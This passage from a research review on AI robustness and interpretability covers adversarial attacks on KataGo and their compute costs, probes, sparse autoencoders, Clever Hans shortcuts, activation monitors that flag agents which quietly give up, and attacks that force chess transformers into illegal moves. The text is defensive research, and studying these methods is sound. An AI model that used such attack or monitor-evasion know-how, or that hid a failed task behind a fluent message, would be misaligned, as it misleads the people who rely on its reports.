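Developers who find a failure usually save the inputs that caused it and rerun them after each update. For KataGo, this check would have made the failure look fixed when it was not. In May 2024, the cyclic adversary whose positions KataGo had trained on won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, but the adversary with the larger loop won 75% at the same setting.

A fixed set of known failures measures how well the system has learned to handle those cases. If it still fails on them, the repair is incomplete. If it passes, it may have learned the general rule, such as how to tell when a loop is in danger, or only how to handle the cases it has seen. Both solutions get the same score on this set, which is another example of underspecification. To tell them apart, the tester has to search the repaired system for new failures.

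An adversary trained against a different program can provide a first test that takes little effort. The ninth adversary from the series of attacks and defences had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but it won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Those wins are enough to show that KataGo's own defence was incomplete. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a defence works. The transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but lost most of its games to a retrained version with far more search.

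The new search also has to be good enough to find the failures that remain after training. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversaries made slow progress and did poorly against KataGo with 16 or more visits. If the researchers had stopped after the eighth round, they could have concluded that training had nearly removed the weakness. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier versions of KataGo too, even with 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries probably got stuck refining the first attack that worked at all. The original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred days of computation before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

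### Does each attack cost more than the last?

On a more optimistic reading, defences don't have to be perfect if each one increases the work needed for the next attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a research summary from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that new attacks on defended versions of KataGo were harder to find and took more computation than attacks on the undefended program.

The nine rounds provide the strongest evidence for this. The first adversary reached opponents with 1,024 visits after 238 days of training on one graphics processor, while the ninth took 1,005 days to reach opponents with 512. Including all its predecessors, the ninth adversary took 7,337 days to train, more than three times the original adversary's 2,223. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original had won 97%. Part of the difference in training time is waste, however, and the researchers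 think they could have skipped 420 days in the fourth round alone.

The attacks on KataGo's own networks don't show the same rise. The added training fell from 1,155 days for the May 2023 network to 1,098 and then 293 for the next two cyclic attacks, on the December and May 2024 networks, while the adversaries' win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary for the December network had an unnecessarily long curriculum and happened to settle on a narrow kind of loop that was hard to improve. They don't think the May 2024 network was easier to exploit. The adversary with 293 days of added training also did better against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games to the other adversary's 27%. The amount of training one attack takes is therefore a noisy measure of how robust a program is.

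The answer also depends on what the attacker already has. Somebody starting from nothing would have needed 3,671 days to reproduce the attack on the May 2024 network, about 65% more than the original attack took. Somebody who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only the last 293 of those days. As a share of the compute used to train the victim, the attack fell slightly, from 10% to 9%, because KataGo's own training had nearly doubled in the meantime. (Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.) For the adversary that beat the transformer, the share was 467%, mainly because the researchers trained the transformer so briefly, so the high figure is not good evidence that the transformer is robust.

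An attack's success also depends on how much the victim searches. After about 500 days of training, the first outside attack on the program that had gone through nine rounds of defensive training won over 60% of games when the program used 256 visits. This was sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the attack never won more than a few percent of games. The greater difficulty of attacking KataGo when it searches more therefore gives almost no protection to someone who runs it with little search.

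On these figures, the defences increased the total resources needed to attack a deeply searching program by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.3. This gain is modest, and the results give no evidence that it compounds with each repair.

Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute, though. Over the nine rounds, the defence stages took 282 GPU-days and the attack stages took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and that the obstacle is the compute needed to find them. They suggest, but didn't test, developing faster attack methods, training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker is probing it.

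## Can internal representations reveal a failure that scores do not show?

Finding new attacks on KataGo took far more computation than training against them. Examining a network's activations takes much less computation than that search, so it would be valuable if it could replace some of it. People use activations both to discover unknown failure modes and to flag individual answers as probably wrong as the system gives them. A flag can be useful even if nobody knows what went wrong, but a discovery has to be specific enough that somebody can describe the failure and test it on new inputs.

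### Reading a chosen property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property of an input from the network's activations. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with and without the property, runs them through the network and records the activations h of one layer. The weights of the network stay fixed. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights w and a constant b, so that

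p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for inputs with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs it has not seen, and usually repeats the process for every layer to find where the property is easiest to read.

A common measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for failures gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two failures, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three successes. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so it is easy to compare across tests but is a poor guide to how many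 alarms will be false.

A probe's score depends on its labels as well as on what the network represents. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took about 9,500 Go games with written comments by human reviewers and trained probes to predict which Go terms the comment on a position would contain. On the program ELF OpenGo, the AUROC was 0.91 for "pincer", a simple corner attack, but only 0.73 for "eye". The network may still represent eyes well, since reviewers often don't mention eyes that both players can see. When Tomlin and colleagues instead labelled a few patterns by applying rules to the board, the average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.70 for the terms. A high score can also mislead. The ordinary word "opponents", included as a control, scored 0.89, probably because reviewers tend to use it in particular kinds of position.

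### Finding features without labels

A probe can only test for a property that somebody has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained, without labels, to pick out patterns that recur in the activations. Researchers use it because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret one by one.

The autoencoder is a small auxiliary network with two steps. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, give its standard form. The first step turns a list h of d activations into a longer list z of D feature values, and the second tries to rebuild the original activations from z:

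z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the space of activations, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

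For example, suppose a layer has two activations, h = (3, 4), and an autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ, or by setting the third alone to 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If the combination (0.6, 0.8) comes up often enough in the data, training will therefore tend to produce a feature for it.

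The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a researcher has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, guess what they have in common, and check the guess on other inputs.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

The best-known discovery of this kind predates sparse autoencoders. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs: a neural network and an older design that computes statistics over small patches of the picture. They did about equally well on horses. The longer preprint of the same title (2019) reports their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. The network scored 81.6% and the older classifier 80.5%. The difference is not statistically significant.

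The researchers then asked which pixels had produced each decision, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and distributes it backwards through the layers. If Rⱼ is the share assigned to unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, then unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

For example, a unit with a share of 8 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. At the end, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

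The most relevant pixels for the neural network lay on the horse and rider, while those for the older classifier often lay on a small line of text in a bottom corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and other kinds of picture generally did not. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag had helped raise the classifier's score. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

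Checking thousands of relevance maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the work. They computed a map for every picture of a horse, shrank the maps to a common size, and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm. The older classifier's maps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other things found near riders. In the last two, it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

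Some of the same researchers had already reported the tag in 2016, so finding it again mainly showed that the clustering worked. The new discovery was that the neural network had learned to use padding as evidence of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by extending their borders, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Nobody had noticed the problem when examining the maps for all 20 kinds of object by eye, but the clustering separated it out. Changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's output.

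These faults were visible inside the classifiers when they labeled ordinary pictures correctly, so the tester needed a picture of a car with a horse tag only to confirm the problem. KataGo's error with loops, by contrast, would probably not have shown in its activations during ordinary games.

### A fault that spreads to other systems

Developers now often take a large network that someone else trained on unlabelled or captioned pictures and add a small classifier for their own task. If the large network relies on the wrong features, every classifier built on it may do the same. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults by analysing which parts of two pictures make the network treat them as similar.

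One of their examples imitates the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID patients were available. They combined a large hospital collection, which had no COVID cases, with a smaller public one that had both cases and non-cases. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and captions, reached an average accuracy of 88.6% across the two classes. It classified every image from the hospital collection correctly, but in the public collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the people who didn't have it.

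The similarity analysis suggested why. PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of COVID patients as similar partly because they had similar lettering, which would not help distinguish cases from non-cases within the public collection. The 40% comes from only 25 pictures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Comparing the model's outputs on the two collections would also have exposed the problem, but unlike the similarity analysis, that requires knowing which collection each picture came from.

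Researchers tested the cause more directly in a second example. CLIP, a general network trained on pictures and captions from the internet, treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP was right 85.0% of the time, but 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. After they removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy rose to 85.0% with the logos and was 85.2% without them.

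Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each photograph with pictures of sound products. Their analysis showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. They predicted that this would make it fragile, and tested it by shrinking the photographs with a better method, which smooths out such detail. The share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the pictures slightly before they reached the detector restored almost all of its performance. The researchers used the internal analysis to choose an output test they might not otherwise have thought of.

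### Checking whether a game program uses what it represents

In games, researchers can start from concepts that players already teach each other. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studies a program trained by the AlphaZero method to play Hex. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides wins. One basic concept is the bridge, a pair of a player's pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other. Another is the dead cell, an empty cell that can't affect the result no matter who fills it.

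For each of nine concepts, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the concept and some with the same pieces scattered at random. They trained a probe on every layer, then a second set of probes on scrambled versions of the boards. They rearranged the cells the same way on every board, so each board held as much information as before but made no sense as a Hex position. The difference in accuracy between the two probes, called selectivity, measures how much the probe benefited from what the network had learned about Hex. If a probe does as well on scrambled boards, it may be working out the answer itself.

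A probe may find a concept that the program doesn't use in its decisions, and can even find the right answer in a system that then gives the wrong one. Lovering and colleagues therefore paired each probe with a behavioural test of 100 boards. In the test for the bridge, the opponent attacks a bridge, and the program loses unless it makes the one reply that completes the connection. By the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces.

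The program did worse with dead cells and with cells that a player can make dead. Probes detected these concepts less accurately, and the program filled such cells in 25% of the tests. Its win rate would not show this, because a wasted move in a won position doesn't change the result. For the same reason, training did little to discourage such moves. The weakness is mild, and would matter most to someone learning good habits from the program.

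The program began to pass the behavioural tests before the probe results improved, apparently because its tree search found the right moves first and the network later learned to imitate the search. A poor probe result therefore doesn't show that the whole program lacks an ability. The researchers also didn't check whether the program made mistakes on the boards where the probe failed, so the link between representation and play is only a correlation.

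### Tracing a missed checkmate

Newer methods let researchers trace an error through a network in more detail. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studies a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without search. It uses variants of the sparse autoencoder that predict the output of each part of a layer instead of reconstructing the activations they receive. Their features therefore describe steps in the computation, and researchers can switch one off and measure the effect on later features and on the model's move.

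In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to taking a knight with a pawn. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* attributes the low probability to a feature that marks the player's own pawns. When the researchers switched this feature off for a single pawn near White's king, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network had put too much weight on defence.

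The experiment shows that the pawn matters, but it is weaker evidence about why. The feature is active only on the player's own pawns, so switching it off amounts to hiding the pawn from the network. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect, raising the probability of checkmate to 91.7%. Switching off the pawn feature also weakened a later feature connected with exchanging queens. But suppressing that later feature directly raised the probability by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the effect must come from something else.

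The names of the more complicated features are also approximate. The researchers wrote a rule for each one and compared it with the feature's activity. For a feature named for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, the rule held on 67% of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 10% of the squares where the rule held. The map of the features helped to explain a known mistake, but it was not needed to find that mistake, because any chess program can recognise a checkmate in one move.

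### Flagging a badly drawn tumour

Unlike an explanation of a mistake, a warning has to come before somebody acts on the answer. Ma and colleagues tried to provide such warnings for models that outline tumours in medical scans. These models can draw a plausible outline in the wrong place, which a doctor then has to notice. The researchers counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score fell below a threshold. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. For example, two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels score 0.5.

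Researchers adapted MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, to prostate cancer using a collection of 1,500 scans. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,536 features on each of six layers. They then trained a standard classifier to predict failures from all 9,216 features, using scans with known correct outlines. Failed cases typically activated fewer features, and less strongly. In one failed case, a feature that normally responds to tumours was almost inactive, though features for the surrounding parts of the prostate were active as usual.

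The most informative test used 158 scans from a different collection, with no further training. The detector had an AUROC of 0.736, while four measures based on the model's output confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. The internal features evidently contained information about failures that these confidence measures missed.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the detector had learned from labelled failures while the confidence measures involved no training. A classifier trained on the size and shape of the outline, or on the full map of pixel probabilities, might have come closer to the detector's performance. The model was also far from reliable. In tests of different versions of the method, the average Dice score was only about 50%, even after the detector had removed suspicious parts of the outlines. Ma and colleagues call the pattern a "feeling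 of error" but acknowledge that it is a correlation. A faint or ambiguous tumour could produce both weak tumour features and a bad outline, even if the network contained no signal about its own mistakes.

### Flagging an agent that gives up

Language models can also act as agents, carrying out a task in several steps using software tools. An agent may stop before finishing and still end with a fluent, polite message. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested whether activations reveal such failures and compared the results with those from much simpler signals.

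Their agent, an open model called Llama-3.1-8B, handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. A run counted as a success only if it left the company's database in the correct state. Of 660 runs, 64 succeeded. The researchers recorded the agent's activations just before each action, and calculated the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each activation over the successful runs. For step t of a new run, the score is

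zₜ = √( (1/d) Σᵢ ((hₜᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² ),

where d is the number of activations. A score of 1 is about typical of successful runs, and higher scores mean that the step is more unusual. The score of the whole run is that of its most unusual step. Unlike the tumour detector, this one learns nothing from failures, though somebody must identify a set of successful runs. When scoring one of those runs, the researchers left it out of the calculation of the means and standard deviations.

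The last column of the table gives the AUROC after a correction for the length of the transcript.

| Signal | AUROC | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.679 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | – |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | – |
| Meaning of the text, compared with successful runs | 0.551 | 0.543 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 | – |

To correct for length, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line predicting each score from the logarithm of the transcript's length, then ranked the runs by the part of the score that the line did not predict. The result for activations fell by 0.108, more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Part of the reason may be that each run is scored by its most unusual step, and a longer run has more chances to contain one. Counting the steps alone gives 0.716. Activations therefore add information, but reporting only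 the uncorrected 0.787 would exaggerate how much.

Some failures in the test were easy to spot by other means, for example because a tool had returned an error. When the researchers kept only runs without such errors, 73 failures and 62 successes remained from two sets of runs. The AUROC on these runs was 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is slightly better than guessing.

The detector would also produce many false alarms in practice, because most deployed agents succeed far more often than this one. If an operator accepts alarms on 10% of successful runs, the reported results imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it will flag about 32 of them, along with 95 successful runs, so only a quarter of the alarms will be correct. If only 10 runs fail, it will flag about 6 failures and 99 successes. The AUROC is the same in both cases.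 Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs a person should review first.

The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders trained only on successful runs. On four sets of tasks, the best single feature had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.65. The distance over all activations did better on every set, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.80. This is consistent with the tumour study, whose classifier combined thousands of features. Both results suggest that the signs of failure are spread over many activations, so monitoring one feature is unlikely to be enough.

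An agent can be in an unusual state without failing, as Gleave and colleagues found with the robot opponent that moved at random. Giving up was also easier to detect than a confident wrong answer. On school mathematics problems, the AUROC for activations was 0.733 with one model but only 0.63 with another, slightly below the 0.67 for comparing the text. The successful runs used as a reference must also come from the same agent doing the same kind of work, so an operator who changes the model has to collect new ones.

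### What somebody has to supply first

Most of these methods need labelled failures or a concept that somebody thought to look for. The tumour detector learned from outlines that doctors' annotations showed to be wrong, and the Hex probes covered nine patterns from player guides. The agent detector needs only successful runs, but it can only flag a run as unusual.

Clustering relevance maps comes closest to open-ended discovery, since it requires neither labelled failures nor a list of concepts. It still requires a person who can recognise a bad reason for a prediction. Anybody can see that a line of text in the corner of a picture doesn't make it a picture of a horse. It would be much harder to judge whether a superhuman Go program is right to rely on some distant stones in a group of positions.

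The method also needs inputs on which the fault is active, such as the games KataGo lost to the adversary. Researchers could use those games to train a probe that detects an endangered loop, which might take less compute than retraining the whole program. But the probe's labels would cover only the loops the adversary had built, and the defended versions of KataGo still lost to larger loops after training on such examples.

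## When does a readable representation give false reassurance?

When a probe reads a property accurately from a network's activations, the network encodes that property. The network uses the property only if changing the encoded information would change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, points out that probe accuracy alone is evidence of encoding, not of use. A developer who overlooks this difference may trust a system because its activations contain the right facts, even if those facts have little effect on what the system does.

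### Chess models that almost always play legal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) studied this in chess, where a program can check every move against the rules. They trained 24 networks on lists of moves such as "e2e4", which moves a piece from square e2 to square e4. The networks never received a board or the rules. All 24 used the transformer design of GPT-2, an early language model, but differed in training method and in which of six collections of games they learned from.

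Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it never breaks the rules after a legal sequence of moves. Let L(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and m(s) the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ L(s) for every legal sequence s after which a legal move exists.

Soundness doesn't require good moves. It is a worst-case standard, so a single counterexample disproves it. The models did very well on average, and those trained on the three largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in 10,000 new games.

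To find counterexamples, the researchers wrote programs that play White, always legally, and try to draw an illegal reply. The strongest needs no training, unlike the adversaries that beat KataGo. It tries each legal move a, runs the model, and finds the illegal reply b that the model considers most likely. It then plays

a* = the move a in L(s) that maximises max M(b | s, a), over all illegal replies b,

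where M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to b. If the likeliest illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one move and 15% after another, the program plays the second. This requires the model's probabilities as well as its moves. For comparison, one opponent moved at random, and another always played the legal move that the model considered least likely, which leads to unusual positions. The second did about as well as the random one, so strange positions alone were not an efficient way to cause errors.

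The table covers the six models trained in the usual way, to predict the next move in each game. Each attack started from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training data. The last column is for a variant of the strongest attack that adds the probabilities of the illegal replies instead of using only the largest.

| Training games | Legal moves in new games | Games failed against random opponent | Games failed against attack |
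|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million by chess programs | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million by people online | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

The columns differ partly because the model has many chances to fail in each game. The online games average about 70 moves, or 35 for each side. Since 0.9985^35 ≈ 0.95, randomly distributed errors would affect about one game in twenty.

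The model trained on human games looks the most reliable under attack, but this result depends on the openings. People play sensible moves, so a model that imitates them puts most of its probability on a few moves and tends to stay in familiar positions. The main attack succeeded in 38% to 39% of games from familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity began the games with random legal moves instead, it succeeded in 67% of games after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Even the random opponent's success rate rose from 11% to 50%.

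These figures count both games in which the model made an illegal move and games in which it declared the game over too early. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the main attack forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and made the model wrongly declare the game over in 50.2%. Ending early is a more excusable mistake for the model trained on human games, since about 70% of its training games stopped early through resignation, an agreed draw or a player running out of time.

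The length of the games also matters. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models became unreliable almost immediately after that point. Models trained to predict all the legal moves, instead of the one actually played, usually lasted longer under attack but still failed in the end, so counting only eventual failures would miss the improvement. For example, among models trained on 10 million random games, the average game against the main attack lasted 81 moves when the model had learned to predict all legal moves and 51 when it had learned to predict the move played.

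### A correct board and an illegal move

A network may make an illegal move because its activations encode the wrong board. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity trained a probe on the last layer of each network to predict whether each square was empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece it held. For the model trained on human games, the probe was right on 97.0% of squares, but this figure is inflated because most squares are empty late in a game. On squares that held a piece, or where the probe predicted one, it was right 91.8% of the time.

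Half of the 24 networks were trained jointly with their probes, which rewarded the networks for making the board easy to read. With the larger collections of games, these probes were right on over 99.9% of squares, but the models still broke the rules. With 10 million random games, the main attack succeeded in 97.6% of games with joint training and 97.2% without it. Joint training may have helped the model trained on human games slightly. After 60 random moves, the attack succeeded in 80% of games instead of 86%, but this compares only two training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

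Balogh and Jelasity also attacked the probe by having White play whichever legal move would make the probe's prediction of the board least accurate. This reduced the probe's accuracy, but it was a poor way to make the model play illegal moves. Against the usual model trained on human games, after 60 random opening moves, the attack led to an illegal move in 24.5% of games, about half as often as when White moved at random.

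They then checked whether the illegal moves in these games would have been legal on the board that the probe read. If they had been, a mistaken board could explain them. For models trained on the three largest collections, this was true of only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves. The rest broke the rules on the probe's board as well. (The paper's running text describes these percentages the other way round, but its conclusion fits only the reading in the table's caption, which is the one given here.)

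The kinds of error also suggest that the models more often had trouble with the rules than with the board. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving the opponent's piece, would suggest that the network had the wrong board. More often, the models tried to move a piece that was blocked or had to stay where it was, or broke a more complicated rule, for example by moving a king next to the other king. A network could make these mistakes with every piece in the right place if it had not learned the rules properly.

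A language model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is readable from its internal state. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to pick a value from many candidates. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer could still find the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times as often as guessing would. A developer who saw only the probe's result would greatly overestimate how often the model answers correctly.

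### Why the last layer can mislead

Balogh and Jelasity also looked for a connection between the probe and the choice of move by comparing two gradients. The gradient of an error measure is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that error fastest. If g₁ is the gradient for the next move and g₂ the gradient for the probe's board, their cosine distance is

1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖).

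The measure is 0 if the gradients of the probe's error and the model's next-move error point the same way, and 1 if they are perpendicular. In all 24 models, the average was between 0.966 and 1.000. A small change that damages the probe's reading as fast as possible therefore has almost no effect on the model's error in predicting the next move. With 768 activations, two random directions would usually be about this close to perpendicular, so the result gives no sign of a connection between the probe's reading and the model's predictions.

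Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board that the probe reads has no causal role in choosing the next move. The evidence supports this for the last layer, but the network might use the board in earlier layers to work out the legal moves. By the last layer, the board could be left over from a finished calculation. The researchers didn't edit the encoded board in any layer to see whether the move changed.

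An experiment on a much simpler task shows why the layer matters. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counted the black shapes in a picture perfectly in tests. They ran it on pictures with different numbers of shapes and copied activations from one run into another. In the middle layers, copying the activations for a shape present in both pictures could change the answer from 1 to 2, although probes read the count from such activations poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the activations for the same part of the picture with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer.

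The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures, though all in one network with an artificial task. A probe can therefore mislead by doing best in a layer where the information no longer affects the output, or by doing badly in a layer that strongly affects the output.

### Othello boards that a network does use

Earlier work on the board game Othello did include edits, and they changed the network's moves as predicted. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any line of opposing discs trapped between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they excluded all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, the rate on test games was still only 0.02%,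 so the network had not simply memorised whole games.

A probe read the state of each square with an error of 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26% on a network with random weights, so most of this accuracy depended on what Othello-GPT had learned. The researchers then adjusted the activations, starting in a middle layer, until the probe read a different colour on one square. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that could never arise in a legal game.

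Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simpler probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. It was right on up to 99.6% of squares. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. But the board does not fully explain the network's moves. In the second half of the game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably also used shortcuts.

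Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the state of the board using many local rules instead of one general method. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just taken square A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a general method.

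Editing the encoded board shows that the network uses it in the positions tested, but a patchwork of local rules could still produce the wrong board in other positions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello all learned similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show how reliably each network computes the board.

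### A good map and a wrong turn

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that neither legal next moves nor accurate probes are good evidence that a network has learned the structure behind its data. They illustrate the problem with legal moves using a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would still choose a legal one in over 99% of positions, because full columns are rare.

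"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses transformers trained on routes through Manhattan as its main example. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or southwest. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from approximately shortest routes, and a third from random walks. Almost all the turns they predicted were legal, and probes read the current intersection correctly 91% to 99% of the time.

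Vafa and colleagues then tested whether each network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination, as any real map requires. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. The map they drew from the random-walk network's routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so scattered mistakes did not explain the result.

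The networks also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the network trained on shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its journeys legally. When they replaced 75%, the network trained on random walks completed about half, and the others completed none.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the random-walk network's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this position, they edited the activations, subtracting the direction for the taxi's actual intersection and adding the direction for one next to the destination. In 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the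 destination from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used random intersections instead.

The network made illegal turns mainly because it failed to keep track of the taxi's position. It encodes over 4,500 intersections as directions in a small part of its activations, so the directions overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and signals for others interfere. The network may then make a turn that is legal at another intersection but not where the taxi is. Such rides were very rare in training and much more common in the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of rides with many detours that reached their destination rose from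 63.1% to 71.9%.

Vafa and colleagues had therefore found real failures, but the map they drew from the outputs did not separate what the network had learned about the streets from how well it tracked the taxi. Their conclusion fits the other two networks better. By Beckmann and colleagues' standard, only 12.7% of intersections were reliably readable in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on approximately shortest routes. The original probes had read the current intersection correctly over 90% of the time in both. The two measures use different probing methods, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but the original probes' high accuracy clearly did not mean that most intersections were reliably readable.

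A network can behave incorrectly even when it has an accurate representation and uses it. In the ordinary test rides, Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position from the random-walk network with 99% accuracy, yet 8.5% of the rides included an illegal turn. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the correct intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for other intersections still caused the error. A monitor that reported only the strongest signal would have given the correct position in all of these cases.

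### The same output from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a network behaves perfectly but is poorly organised internally. The paper compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes in the coordinates of a point and gives its colour, so the complete picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

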